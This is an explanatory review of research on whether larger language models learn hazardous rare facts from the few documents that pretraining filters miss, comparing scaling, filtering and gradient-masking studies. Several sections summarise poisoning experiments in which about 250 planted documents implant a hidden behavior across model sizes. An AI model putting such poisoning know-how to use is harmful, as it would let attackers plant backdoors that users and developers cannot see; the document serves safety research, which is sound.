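# Whether larger language models learn hazardous long-tail facts from fewer pretraining documents

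## What it means to learn a rare fact from a few documents

A large language model picks up most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. A developer who does not want a model to know how to build a weapon can therefore remove the relevant text before pretraining begins, but every filter misses some of it. Whether the remaining text matters depends on how many times a model has to see a fact to learn it, and on whether that number changes with the size of the model. Size matters because developers can test a filter cheaply with a proxy run, which pretrains a small model on the filtered text before the expensive full-sized run. If large models learn from fewer documents than small ones do, the small model can fail to learn a fact that the full-sized model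 then learns from the text the filter missed.

### Size, data and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The models in the research on rare facts have anywhere from a few million of them to 176 billion. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it falls quite regularly as models and training sets grow. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the usual formula:

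L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that remains for any model because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments (α is about 0.46 and β about 0.51 in the fit that Huang and colleagues use). Model size and data appear in separate terms, so extra text cannot bring a small model's loss below L₀ + A/N^α.

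Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large gets half as much text. Compute-optimal training uses the model size and amount of text that give the lowest loss for a given budget, and both grow as the budget rises. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters this way, and the largest got 260 billion tokens, or twenty per parameter. Larger models are therefore normally trained on larger corpora, which contain more hazardous documents if they are drawn from the same sources.

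### What a filter removes and what it leaves

A hazard filter is meant to remove hazardous documents from a corpus. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) can work in two steps. A keyword list first flags any document with at least two terms typical of hazardous biology, and a small trained classifier then scores the flagged documents and discards those above a set threshold. Filter recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and the hazardous documents that stay in the training data are called residual documents. The keyword list had a recall of 98% on a labelled test set, but this may overstate its recall because the list had already flagged the web pages in that set.

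Hazardous documents get through filters mostly because pretraining corpora are so large. A corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this pushes developers towards keyword lists, rules of thumb and lightweight classifiers, which miss content that takes context to understand. Hazardous passages also turn up inside otherwise harmless documents. The examples used to train a classifier can also be too narrow. O'Brien and colleagues started from labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam question, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to narrow the gap.

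A developer can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more hazardous text, but this also removes useful science. Even then, the classifier may miss some relevant text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a classifier detects text about a subject, but some of the text that builds a model's ability in that subject may not be recognizably about it.

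### Documents and exposures

A long-tail fact is one that very few training documents state. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers define it by frequency, others by gaps in what a corpus covers. For filtering, the relevant measure is frequency. Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of text, so it reinforces common facts regularly but rare ones only occasionally, and later text can overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones.

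An exposure is one instance of a model training on text that states a given fact. The exposure threshold is the number of exposures at which a model of a given size has an even chance of learning the fact. Lu and Zhang (2026) show how to measure this threshold in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They invented thousands of people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and wrote short biographies that appeared in training 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. After training, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "was born in", and checked the next word. The share of correct answers rises with the number of exposures, and the exposure threshold is the number at which that share crosses one half.

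When a model of 42.5 million parameters was trained on biographies scattered through ordinary web text, its share of correct answers rose from 20% to 80% as exposures to a fact increased from about 10 to 100. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. When the same architecture was trained only on biographies, the steepest rise seems to have come at two to four exposures. The threshold therefore depends on what else the model is learning as well as on its size, so a comparison between sizes has to hold the other training data fixed.

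How often a model sees a fact, and in how many wordings, depends on more than the number of documents that contain it. Ten copies of a page repeat the fact in the same wording, while ten pages by different writers usually state it in ten different ways. Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces the number of copies but leaves the paraphrases. Repeated passes over the data multiply exposures to both. In one run in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the model went through the same 320,000 invented biographies about 100 times. Filtering can also add exposures. O'Brien and colleagues kept the amount of training text constant after filtering by training for slightly more than one full pass, so the model saw some of the remaining documents twice.

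The count can also be too high, because a document may mention a topic without stating the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many documents support the answer to a quiz question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted every document that names both Dante and Florence. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten of their "relevant documents" may therefore include only three or four exposures to the fact, so treating their counts as exposures overstates how many exposures models need.

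### Three tests of learning

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a model has learned something, and a model can pass one and fail another. Gu and colleagues' biographies of invented people include one of Gracie Tessa Howell, who was born in St. Louis.

Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training passage word for word when given its beginning. A model that has seen one page about Howell many times may do this perfectly, St. Louis included. Ask the same model which city Howell comes from, and it may say Chicago, because it has learned a string of words and not an answer to a question. Closed-book accuracy is the share of such factual questions that a model gets right without looking anything up. Here the opposite failure is possible: a model that has seen twenty differently worded pages about Howell may answer at once and be unable to reproduce any of the pages. (The biography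 experiments fall somewhere between the two tests. The model has to supply the fact, but the prompt uses a sentence pattern from training.)

Loss on a domain measures a model's average prediction error over text on a subject. Rathi and Radford use it for a loss-matched comparison, which rates a filtered model by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain, the subject that filtering is meant to keep the model from learning. Domain loss is a reasonable measure of general competence in a subject but a poor measure of whether a model knows a single fact, because most of the text is ordinary English. On a page about Howell, a model that predicts everything else well but gives Chicago instead of St. Louis has nearly the same loss as a model that knows the answer.

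Lu and Zhang trained the same small model twice on the biographies, once with standard 16-bit arithmetic and once with a coarser 4-bit format. The final losses differed by half a percent, yet the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn the same facts. For facts with one to four exposures, its loss on the answer was higher by 0.67 to 0.85 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), so it assigned each correct answer token roughly half the probability that the 16-bit model did. This difference had little effect on the average loss because half of the answer words in the test text belonged to people who had appeared 256 times, and both models knew those. When the invented people appeared in web text instead, the loss test contained no biographies, which is closer to how developers normally measure loss.

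### Fewer documents, the same number, or the same share

If a filter's recall and the share of hazardous documents in the raw text both stay fixed as the corpus grows, the number of hazardous documents that the filter misses grows in proportion to the corpus. The effect on a model depends on how many documents it needs to learn a fact, and three different hypotheses about that number are easy to confuse.

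Larger models may need fewer documents to learn a rare fact. If so, a filter that works for a small model can fail for a larger one trained on the same text. Under compute-optimal training, the filter fails at a smaller model size, because larger models also have larger training sets, which contain more documents that the filter missed.

The number of documents needed may also stay constant as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues found this for poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data to plant a hidden behavior. A near-constant number of documents was enough at every size they tried, although the largest corpus was more than forty times the smallest. If the same holds for hazardous facts, a filter must catch a larger share of hazardous documents as the corpus grows, even if larger models don't learn from fewer documents. Otherwise, the documents it misses will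 accumulate until there are enough to teach the fact. Shilov and colleagues draw this conclusion from the poisoning result, but it is a bit of a stretch, since an attacker designs poisoned documents to work, and models may learn a fact scattered over ordinary web pages differently.

The remaining possibility is that the number of documents needed to learn a fact grows in proportion to the corpus, so that only their share of the corpus matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts in each corpus. They found that a model memorizes a given text less well when the corpus around it is larger. If the effect is proportional, a filter with fixed recall stays as effective as the corpus grows. Models would even become less likely to learn a fact stated in only two or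 three documents in the world, because additional text dilutes it. Two corpus sizes can show that dilution happens, but they are hardly enough to show that it is proportional.

These last two findings probably don't contradict each other. For their result on dilution, Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size on different corpora, whereas Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together. If larger models need fewer documents but larger corpora require more, the two effects could roughly cancel, leaving the number of documents needed nearly constant.

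Gu and colleagues found that larger models begin to memorize the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training text. The number of documents needed still rises if the corpus grows faster than that share shrinks.

### Three views of the residual documents

Shilov and colleagues argue that the hazardous documents classifiers miss matter more as models grow. In their view, larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could produce a dangerous capability, and classifiers have to keep improving.

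Rathi and Radford argue that filtering works better as models grow. In their experiments on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the forget domain widened with scale. They acknowledge that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from the few samples the filter misses.

A less worried view, based mainly on Kandpal and colleagues' results, is that a handful of documents is too few for any model to learn a fact. Even the largest models they tested did poorly on questions with few relevant documents, and they estimated that fixing this by scaling alone would take many orders of magnitude more scale.

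The first and last positions differ on whether a large model's exposure threshold ever drops as low as the number of exposures a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford's claim is instead about how a filtered model compares with an unfiltered one of the same size. A large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one does and still have learned more hazardous facts than the small filtered model. Their claim and Shilov and colleagues' could therefore both be true.

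The tests differ as well. Kandpal and colleagues asked closed-book questions about single facts. Rathi and Radford mostly measured loss over medicine as a whole and asked questions only of their largest models. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, but in models of at most 254 million parameters, so their warning about large models is an inference from other people's work.

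## The view that missed documents matter more as models grow

Shilov and colleagues base their warning on sample efficiency, the tendency of larger models to learn more from each example. If the warning is right, larger models need more accurate classifiers, and accuracy is hard to achieve. They point out that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removes over 8% of the training data, and that more than half of what it removes is harmless, since its precision is only 44% at a recall of 98%.

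The argument needs five premises:

1. Every filter misses some hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues measured this for their own filter.
2. Larger models learn a given fact from fewer exposures. Several groups have measured something close to this, mostly with invented facts and tasks.
3. The number of residual documents does not shrink as models grow. This is an assumption, but it follows if recall stays fixed and larger corpora come from the same sources.
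4. At some model size, the exposure threshold falls below the number of exposures that the residual documents supply. Shilov and colleagues assume this.
5. A model that learns the facts in those documents gains a dangerous capability. They assume this as well, since their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to give meaningful results.

### Evidence for sample efficiency

The evidence for the second premise comes from other groups. Christoph and colleagues found that models differed on infrequent facts, which suggests the premise is true, but their models varied in design as well as size.

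In a cleaner test of model size, Huang and colleagues inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text for models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). Examples appeared anywhere from about a thousand times per batch to once every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better and also did better on examples that were not in the training data.

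Huang and colleagues distinguish this result from sample efficiency. They say a small model can fail to learn part of a data mixture however long it trains, while a larger model learns that part from a limited amount of data. For a developer who relies on proxy runs, this is a bigger problem than a difference in speed. But even at the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches contains roughly 5,000 examples of a task, far more than a handful of documents. The tasks are also general rules that a model can practise on many different examples, unlike a single arbitrary fact such as a birth city.

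Gu and colleagues measured the effect for facts by mixing 10,000 invented biographies into web text, with some groups of people appearing much more often than others. They looked for the frequency at which a model's accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large, trained on the same corpus, could learn a biography from about one-fourteenth as many exposures. This strongly supports the view that larger models are more sample-efficient, at least for short, uniform, invented facts.

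### When part of a language gets past the filter

Shilov and colleagues' main experiment tested what happens when a filter misses text. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation, and treated Spanish as the forget domain. They knew the language of every story, so they could simulate a filter with any recall by letting through a chosen share of the Spanish text. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few percent of that text escaped the filter.

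This is weak evidence about long-tail facts. Spanish made up about 60% of the corpus, so even a filter with 99% recall would leave about seven million tokens, or thousands of stories. Those stories share the same common words and grammar, so training on each one helps the model predict the others. Shilov and colleagues also note in an appendix that reducing loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than reducing it from 3 to 2. We would therefore expect a steep early drop in loss from almost any model trained on a new language, and a drop at a single model size cannot show that larger models learn more from what a filter misses.

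In a more realistic test, they trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the text) as the forget domain. A weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter left the model somewhat worse at predicting biology, presumably because articles in these neighbouring subjects contain some biology.

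Both filters worked well, though. An unfiltered model needed only about 5% of the full training computation to match either filtered model on biology. Shilov and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this result, because loss is only a proxy for capability and frontier models might learn from very few missed examples. The experiment does not test whether frontier models are that sample-efficient.

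### The leakage measure

To compare filtering with their own method, Shilov and colleagues needed a measure of how much a model had learned from Spanish text that nobody had labelled as Spanish. Loss is hard to interpret for this purpose, so they converted it into an equivalent amount of text.

They began by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a reference curve showing the Spanish loss that results from a given number of Spanish tokens. Next they trained a model with their own method, left part of the Spanish unlabelled, and measured its Spanish loss. They then found the point on the reference curve with the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest ordinary models. Leakage is the ratio of the two token counts:

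leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data)

In their example, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007.

Data filtering scores 1 on this measure, whatever the filter's recall or the model's size. A filter only deletes the Spanish text it detects. If it misses 144 million tokens, the result is an ordinary model trained on the English text plus 144 million Spanish tokens. That model lies on the reference curve, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal.

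The score is fixed at 1, so it can't show whether filtering gets worse with scale. Each model size has its own reference curve, so filtering scores 1 for both a large model and a small one even if the large model learns more from the same million missed tokens. A test of the sample-efficiency argument would have to compare the reference curves of different model sizes to see how much the same missed text improves each model.

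Their alternative, selective gradient masking, confines a subject to parameters that the developer sets to zero after training. In the 64-million-parameter model, they reserved one thirty-second of the units in each layer for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish adjusts only the reserved parameters, while some of the English trains the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off. Unlabelled text can adjust everything, but once the reserved part has specialized in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusts that part too. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, an ordinary model could reach the same loss on general topics with 5% less computation. All of these models are tiny, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*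 (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage over filtering at 800 million parameters when half the labels were missing. If the trend holds at larger sizes, missed documents become a bigger problem for filtering as models grow, but not for every method that acts during pretraining.

### A near-constant number of planted documents

Shilov and colleagues base their claim about scale on poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, who trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smallest sizes, 600 million and 2 billion, on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough to change the model's behavior, but 100 were not. The 250 documents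 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Shilov and colleagues summarize Souly and colleagues' result as showing that the number of "malicious or mislabeled samples" needed to influence a model stays roughly constant with scale. But Souly and colleagues tested only malicious samples, and there are two problems with extending their result to documents that a filter missed.

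A constant count is not evidence that larger models need fewer documents. If they did, the 13-billion-parameter model should have changed after fewer documents than the 600-million-parameter model. It may have, but with only three counts tested, the threshold at each size could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could therefore fall by more than half as models grow without affecting the headline result.

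Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts that plot the change against the number of planted documents a model had seen. The change came after roughly 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model and 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and it began after 100 to 125 in the two largest. The number of documents needed appears to fall slightly as models grow, mostly between the smallest model and the others, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

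The number of documents needed could also be falling more than it appears to if, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the extra text in a larger corpus dilutes the planted documents. Gu and colleagues' exponent implies, as a rough estimate, that a model ten times larger can learn a fact at one-fourteenth the frequency. Under compute-optimal training its corpus is also ten times larger, so the number of exposures it needs falls by only about 30%. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the fall would be about 37%, small enough to fit easily between 100 and 250 documents. Neither study made this calculation, and it applies a result about invented biographies to a different kind of learning.

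The runs with half and double the usual amount of training text are evidence against this explanation. For the smallest model, the largest corpus was four times the size of the smallest, yet the change came after about the same number of planted documents. If extra text did not dilute the effect, larger models had no dilution to overcome. Biographies are different, because whether a model learns a biography depends heavily on that biography's share of the training text.

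Adding clean text can still weaken the effect of planted examples when there are barely enough of them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found this in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Clean data weakened the effect of about 500 planted examples, close to the minimum in that experiment, but the effect of 1,500 persisted at every amount of clean data tested. A constant count may therefore be enough only when it is well above the minimum. The number of residual documents about a long-tail fact would more likely be near the minimum or below it.

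### Planted behaviors and ordinary facts

The other problem is that the rest of the corpus interferes more with learning a fact than with learning the behavior that Souly and colleagues planted. Their planted documents all taught the same behavior, and little else in the corpus conflicted with it. To learn that Gracie Tessa Howell was born in St. Louis, a model has to attach one city to one name, while thousands of other sentences about birthplaces teach it to expect London or Chicago. Residual documents are also less consistent than planted ones, and some may get the fact wrong.

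Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of behaviors and left open whether more complex ones need more data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the study's result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

An experiment on planted preferences comes closer to the case of a fact with competition. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted text could make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one of two rival entities. When planted text made up a fixed share of the training tokens, the effect was roughly as strong in large models as in small ones. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the effect was weaker in the larger models. Unless the larger models trained on less text, they saw at least as much planted text as the smaller ones. If they had also learned more from each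 document, the effect should have grown with model size, but it did not. The experiment tested preferences rather than facts, and the models were small, but the result does not support the idea that larger models need fewer documents.

### How much better a filter would have to be

A constant exposure threshold is enough to make the recall a filter needs rise with the corpus, and the size of the rise is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share h of the documents in a corpus state some fact, that the corpus has D documents, and that the filter's recall is r. The filter then leaves (1 − r)hD documents. If each document supplies one exposure and the exposure threshold is T, the model is unlikely to learn the fact as long as

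1 − r < T / (hD)

The left side is the share of relevant documents that the filter misses, and it has to shrink whenever D grows faster than T.

Take the birthplace of a minor poet, and suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million state it. A filter with 98% recall leaves 20 of them. If a model needs 50 exposures, it probably won't learn the birthplace. Now let the model and the corpus both grow tenfold:

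| Exposures the larger model needs | Documents left at 98% recall | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (grows in proportion to the corpus) | 200 | 95% |
| 50 (stays constant) | 200 | 99.5% |
| 35 (falls by 30%) | 200 | 99.65% |

Raising recall from 98% to 99.5% cuts the share of relevant documents missed to a quarter, and the need for it comes entirely from the larger corpus. The further step to 99.65% is small by comparison. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the number of exposures needed grows in proportion to the corpus when the model grows with it. The poisoning experiments and Gu and colleagues' exponent both suggest that it does not. The poisoning experiments used large models but planted behaviors rather than facts, while Gu and colleagues used facts that competed with web text, though invented ones. Since the two agree despite these different weaknesses, the conclusion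 that recall must rise with scale is fairly well supported, provided that larger corpora contain more of the relevant documents.

For the rarest facts, missed documents may not matter more as models grow. If only 40 pages in the world mention a poet's birthplace and the corpus already includes them all, a larger corpus can add copies of those pages but no new sources. A larger model would then learn the birthplace only if its exposure threshold fell far enough. If the threshold fell by 30% for every tenfold increase in model size, halving it would take a model about a hundred times as large.

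The threshold would fall much faster if a developer trained a larger model on the same text instead of enlarging the corpus along with the model. Under Gu and colleagues' exponent, a model ten times larger would need about four exposures to learn a fact that took the smaller model 50. Shilov and colleagues' warning would matter most in this case, although this assumes that a trend measured on short, invented biographies also holds for real facts and much larger models.

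## The view that filtering works better as models grow

Rathi and Radford tested filtering on models of increasing size and found that it worked better in larger ones, whereas Shilov and colleagues expect it to fail in large models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with Rathi and Radford's most thorough filter used about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. With a coarser filter, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

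### Taking medicine out of web text

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry or public health. They trained every model compute-optimally on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

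Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier scores as medical. Token filtering targets individual tokens within a page and has two versions. Loss masking keeps a medical token in the model's input but does not train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token in the input with a blank marker. The factor of 7,000 comes from removal and the factor of 30 from document filtering.

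Document filtering is weaker largely because so much medical text appears in documents about other subjects. The token classifier found some medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged only 18% of documents. At least 19% of documents were therefore more than a tenth medical but passed the document filter. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, since only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

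Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with questions. The filtered ones scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C. The document-filtered model showed more medical knowledge, listing chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery when asked whether lung cancer can be cured.

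### The loss-matched comparison

Because each further reduction in loss costs more computation than the last, Rathi and Radford converted losses into computation:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and record how much computation each one used and its loss on medical text.
2. Plot these points on logarithmic axes and join them with straight lines. The resulting curve gives the loss of an unfiltered model for any amount of computation in between.
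3. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same medical text.
4. Find the point on the curve with that loss, and read off the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach it.
5. Divide the filtered model's computation by that number. The result is the slowdown.

Suppose a developer removes gardening text from a corpus. For unfiltered models, every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss on gardening text by 0.9. The loss is 4.00 with one unit of computation, 3.60 with 10 units, 3.24 with 100 and 2.62 with 10,000. The developer trains two filtered models:

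| Computation used | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered computation for the filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 100 | 100 |

The larger filtered model predicts gardening text better than the smaller one, with a loss of 3.24 instead of 3.60. It is as good as an unfiltered model with 100 units of computation, compared with 10 for the smaller one. The slowdown still rises from 10 to 100 because the unfiltered models improved even faster, so by this measure the filter works ten times better on the larger model.

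The same thing happens whenever both losses follow power laws and the filtered one falls more slowly. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−a) and the filtered loss to C^(−b), where C is computation, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

unfiltered computation for the same loss ∝ C^(b/a)

In the gardening example, b is half of a. For any b between 0 and a, both quantities grow with C, so the filtered model falls further behind even as it improves. Rathi and Radford's medical results fit this pattern. Their filtered models' losses fell as computation increased, but on a shallower slope than the unfiltered models' losses. Larger filtered models would have less medical knowledge than smaller ones only if the slope reversed.

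### The slowdown in terms of model size

Under compute-optimal training, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a slowdown can be converted into a difference in model size. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a factor of about 5.5 in size, so the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so this figure depends on the bottom of the unfiltered curve and is best read as an order of magnitude.

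The same arithmetic shows that larger models still learned more medicine despite document filtering. Between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, computation grew nearly 900-fold, while the slowdown from filtering reached only 30-fold. Even if the filter had not slowed the smallest model, the largest filtered model would match an unfiltered model with about 30 times the smallest model's computation.

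This still seriously challenges a simple version of Shilov and colleagues' warning. Rathi and Radford's filters were imperfect, and the amount of medical text they missed grew with the corpus. Yet the slowdown grew with model size, at least for medicine as a whole and at sizes well below those of current models. It should have shrunk if larger models could make up for filtering by learning more from the missed text.

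Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated much of this setup at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and their results complicate the picture. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to medical questions, which is closer to a test of facts than loss on articles. The gap between document-filtered and unfiltered models stayed roughly flat, at 1.39 for the smallest size and 1.27 for the largest. With token removal, it grew from 2.39 to 3.04. (Part of that increase comes from a stronger filter, since they removed 20% of tokens for the largest model and 15% for the others. Up to 521 million parameters, the gap grew only to 2.61.)

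The gap in loss can stay flat while the slowdown grows, because closing the same gap takes more computation at larger sizes. But a flat gap also means that the document-filtered models improved with size on medical questions about as much as the unfiltered ones did. Document filtering leaves more medical text behind than token removal does, and its gap is the one that did not widen. This is what one would expect if missed text matters more in larger models, although token removal also differs in other ways, such as leaving holes in sentences.

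### Errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford tested how much a filter's mistakes matter by flipping a random share of their classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels raises that to about 19%.

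The slowdown fell roughly as a power law in the error rate. The first few errors reduced it most, and further errors made little difference once the labels were already poor. Missing a small amount of text therefore undoes much of a good filter's effect. Shilov and colleagues found something similar with Spanish stories.

Random errors, however, leave a few scattered words about every disease, while a real classifier tends to miss whole kinds of documents, such as lecture transcripts. Scattered errors may well be worse for average loss on medicine, but clustered errors are more dangerous when the concern is a particular fact, because they can leave a whole page intact.

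A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious. Suppose this leaves 0.1% of the forget domain and 40% of everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model is sample-efficient enough to learn the useful subjects from what remains. When they varied the share of tokens removed, stricter filters brought large enough models closer to the best combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but performance was worse in every domain.

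This defence of filtering relies on the same sample efficiency that worries Shilov and colleagues. A model that can learn enough from the remaining 40% of the biology text can also learn more from the remaining 0.1% of the medical text. The strategy therefore works only if the classifier removes a much larger share of the unwanted text than of the useful text. Rathi and Radford tested it with their best classifier at different thresholds, so they did not show that it works with a poor classifier.

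Another of their experiments is less favourable to the view that filtering improves with scale. They trained token classifiers on cheaper labels, which marked whole sentences or documents as medical. These filters were only slightly worse than the original, but the difference was larger for bigger models. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training, so the later training did not erase what the models had already learned from medical text.

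### Dual-use subjects up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues extended the trend to larger models and to subjects closer to hazardous knowledge. They trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on web text, code and scientific papers. To this they added 1% more text, split equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each subject had about 2.4 million tokens at the smallest model size and about 250 million at the largest.

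At every size, they compared an unfiltered model with one that kept virology but never saw the other three collections. For each subject, they calculated a compute ratio, the fraction of its training at which the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's final loss. They found this point by fitting a curve to about 100 measurements of the unfiltered model's loss during training. A ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model finished with the same loss that the unfiltered model of the same size had halfway through training. Rathi and Radford's slowdown is a related measure, but it compares fully trained models of different sizes, so a compute ratio of 0.5 is not the same as a twofold slowdown.

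The compute ratio on the three removed subjects fell as models grew, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the trend is not limited to medicine. However, Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, and they used loss as their only measure.

They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from other text. Larger models have already learned most of those features, so more of their improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't get. The experiment's design probably contributes too. The dual-use text was always 1% of the general text, so the largest unfiltered model saw about a hundred times as much of it as the smallest did, while its filtered counterpart saw none.

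Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so they removed papers on nuclear physics but not web pages on the subject. Their filtered models could therefore still learn about it from the web pages. But the unfiltered models had the same pages, so the compute ratio measures only how much the papers added, not how much the larger models learned from the pages.

In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that their values are relative to an unfiltered model, and that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the subjects that were filtered out.

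### When half the labels are missing

In the scaling experiment, the filter removed every document in the three collections. Roland and colleagues also tested a filter that missed many of them, using models with 400 million parameters (half the size of those in their main dual-use experiment). They deleted the labels from a random half of the training text. The filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless, so its recall was 50%, and about 10 million tokens on each dual-use subject stayed in the training data.

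The filtered model reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the dual-use subjects, so removing half the text set it back by only 15% of a training run. Roland and colleagues' own method, which confines each subject to a deletable module much as selective gradient masking does, did considerably better, with a ratio of 0.60. However, its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

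The result confirms that filtering depends heavily on recall, but a filter that misses half of the text it should remove is far worse than any a careful developer would use. Roland and colleagues also ran the test at only one model size. Repeating it on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with recall fixed at perhaps 98%, would show directly whether missed text reduces the advantage of filtering as models grow.

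### How far the two views conflict

The clearest example of filtered models improving while falling further behind unfiltered ones comes from protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without those of viruses. They then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Protein models learn patterns in sequences, not facts stated in documents, so this result is weak evidence about exposure thresholds, but it shows that the pattern in the gardening example occurs in practice.

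As models grow, a filter can stop working for a single fact even while the average gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens across the whole subject. In the example of the minor poet's birthplace, the 20 documents that the filter leaves are too few for the small model to learn the fact but enough for a model ten times as large trained on the same text. Without the filter, both models would learn it. The average gap can still widen because the large unfiltered model also learns thousands of rarer facts whose few documents the filter removed completely.

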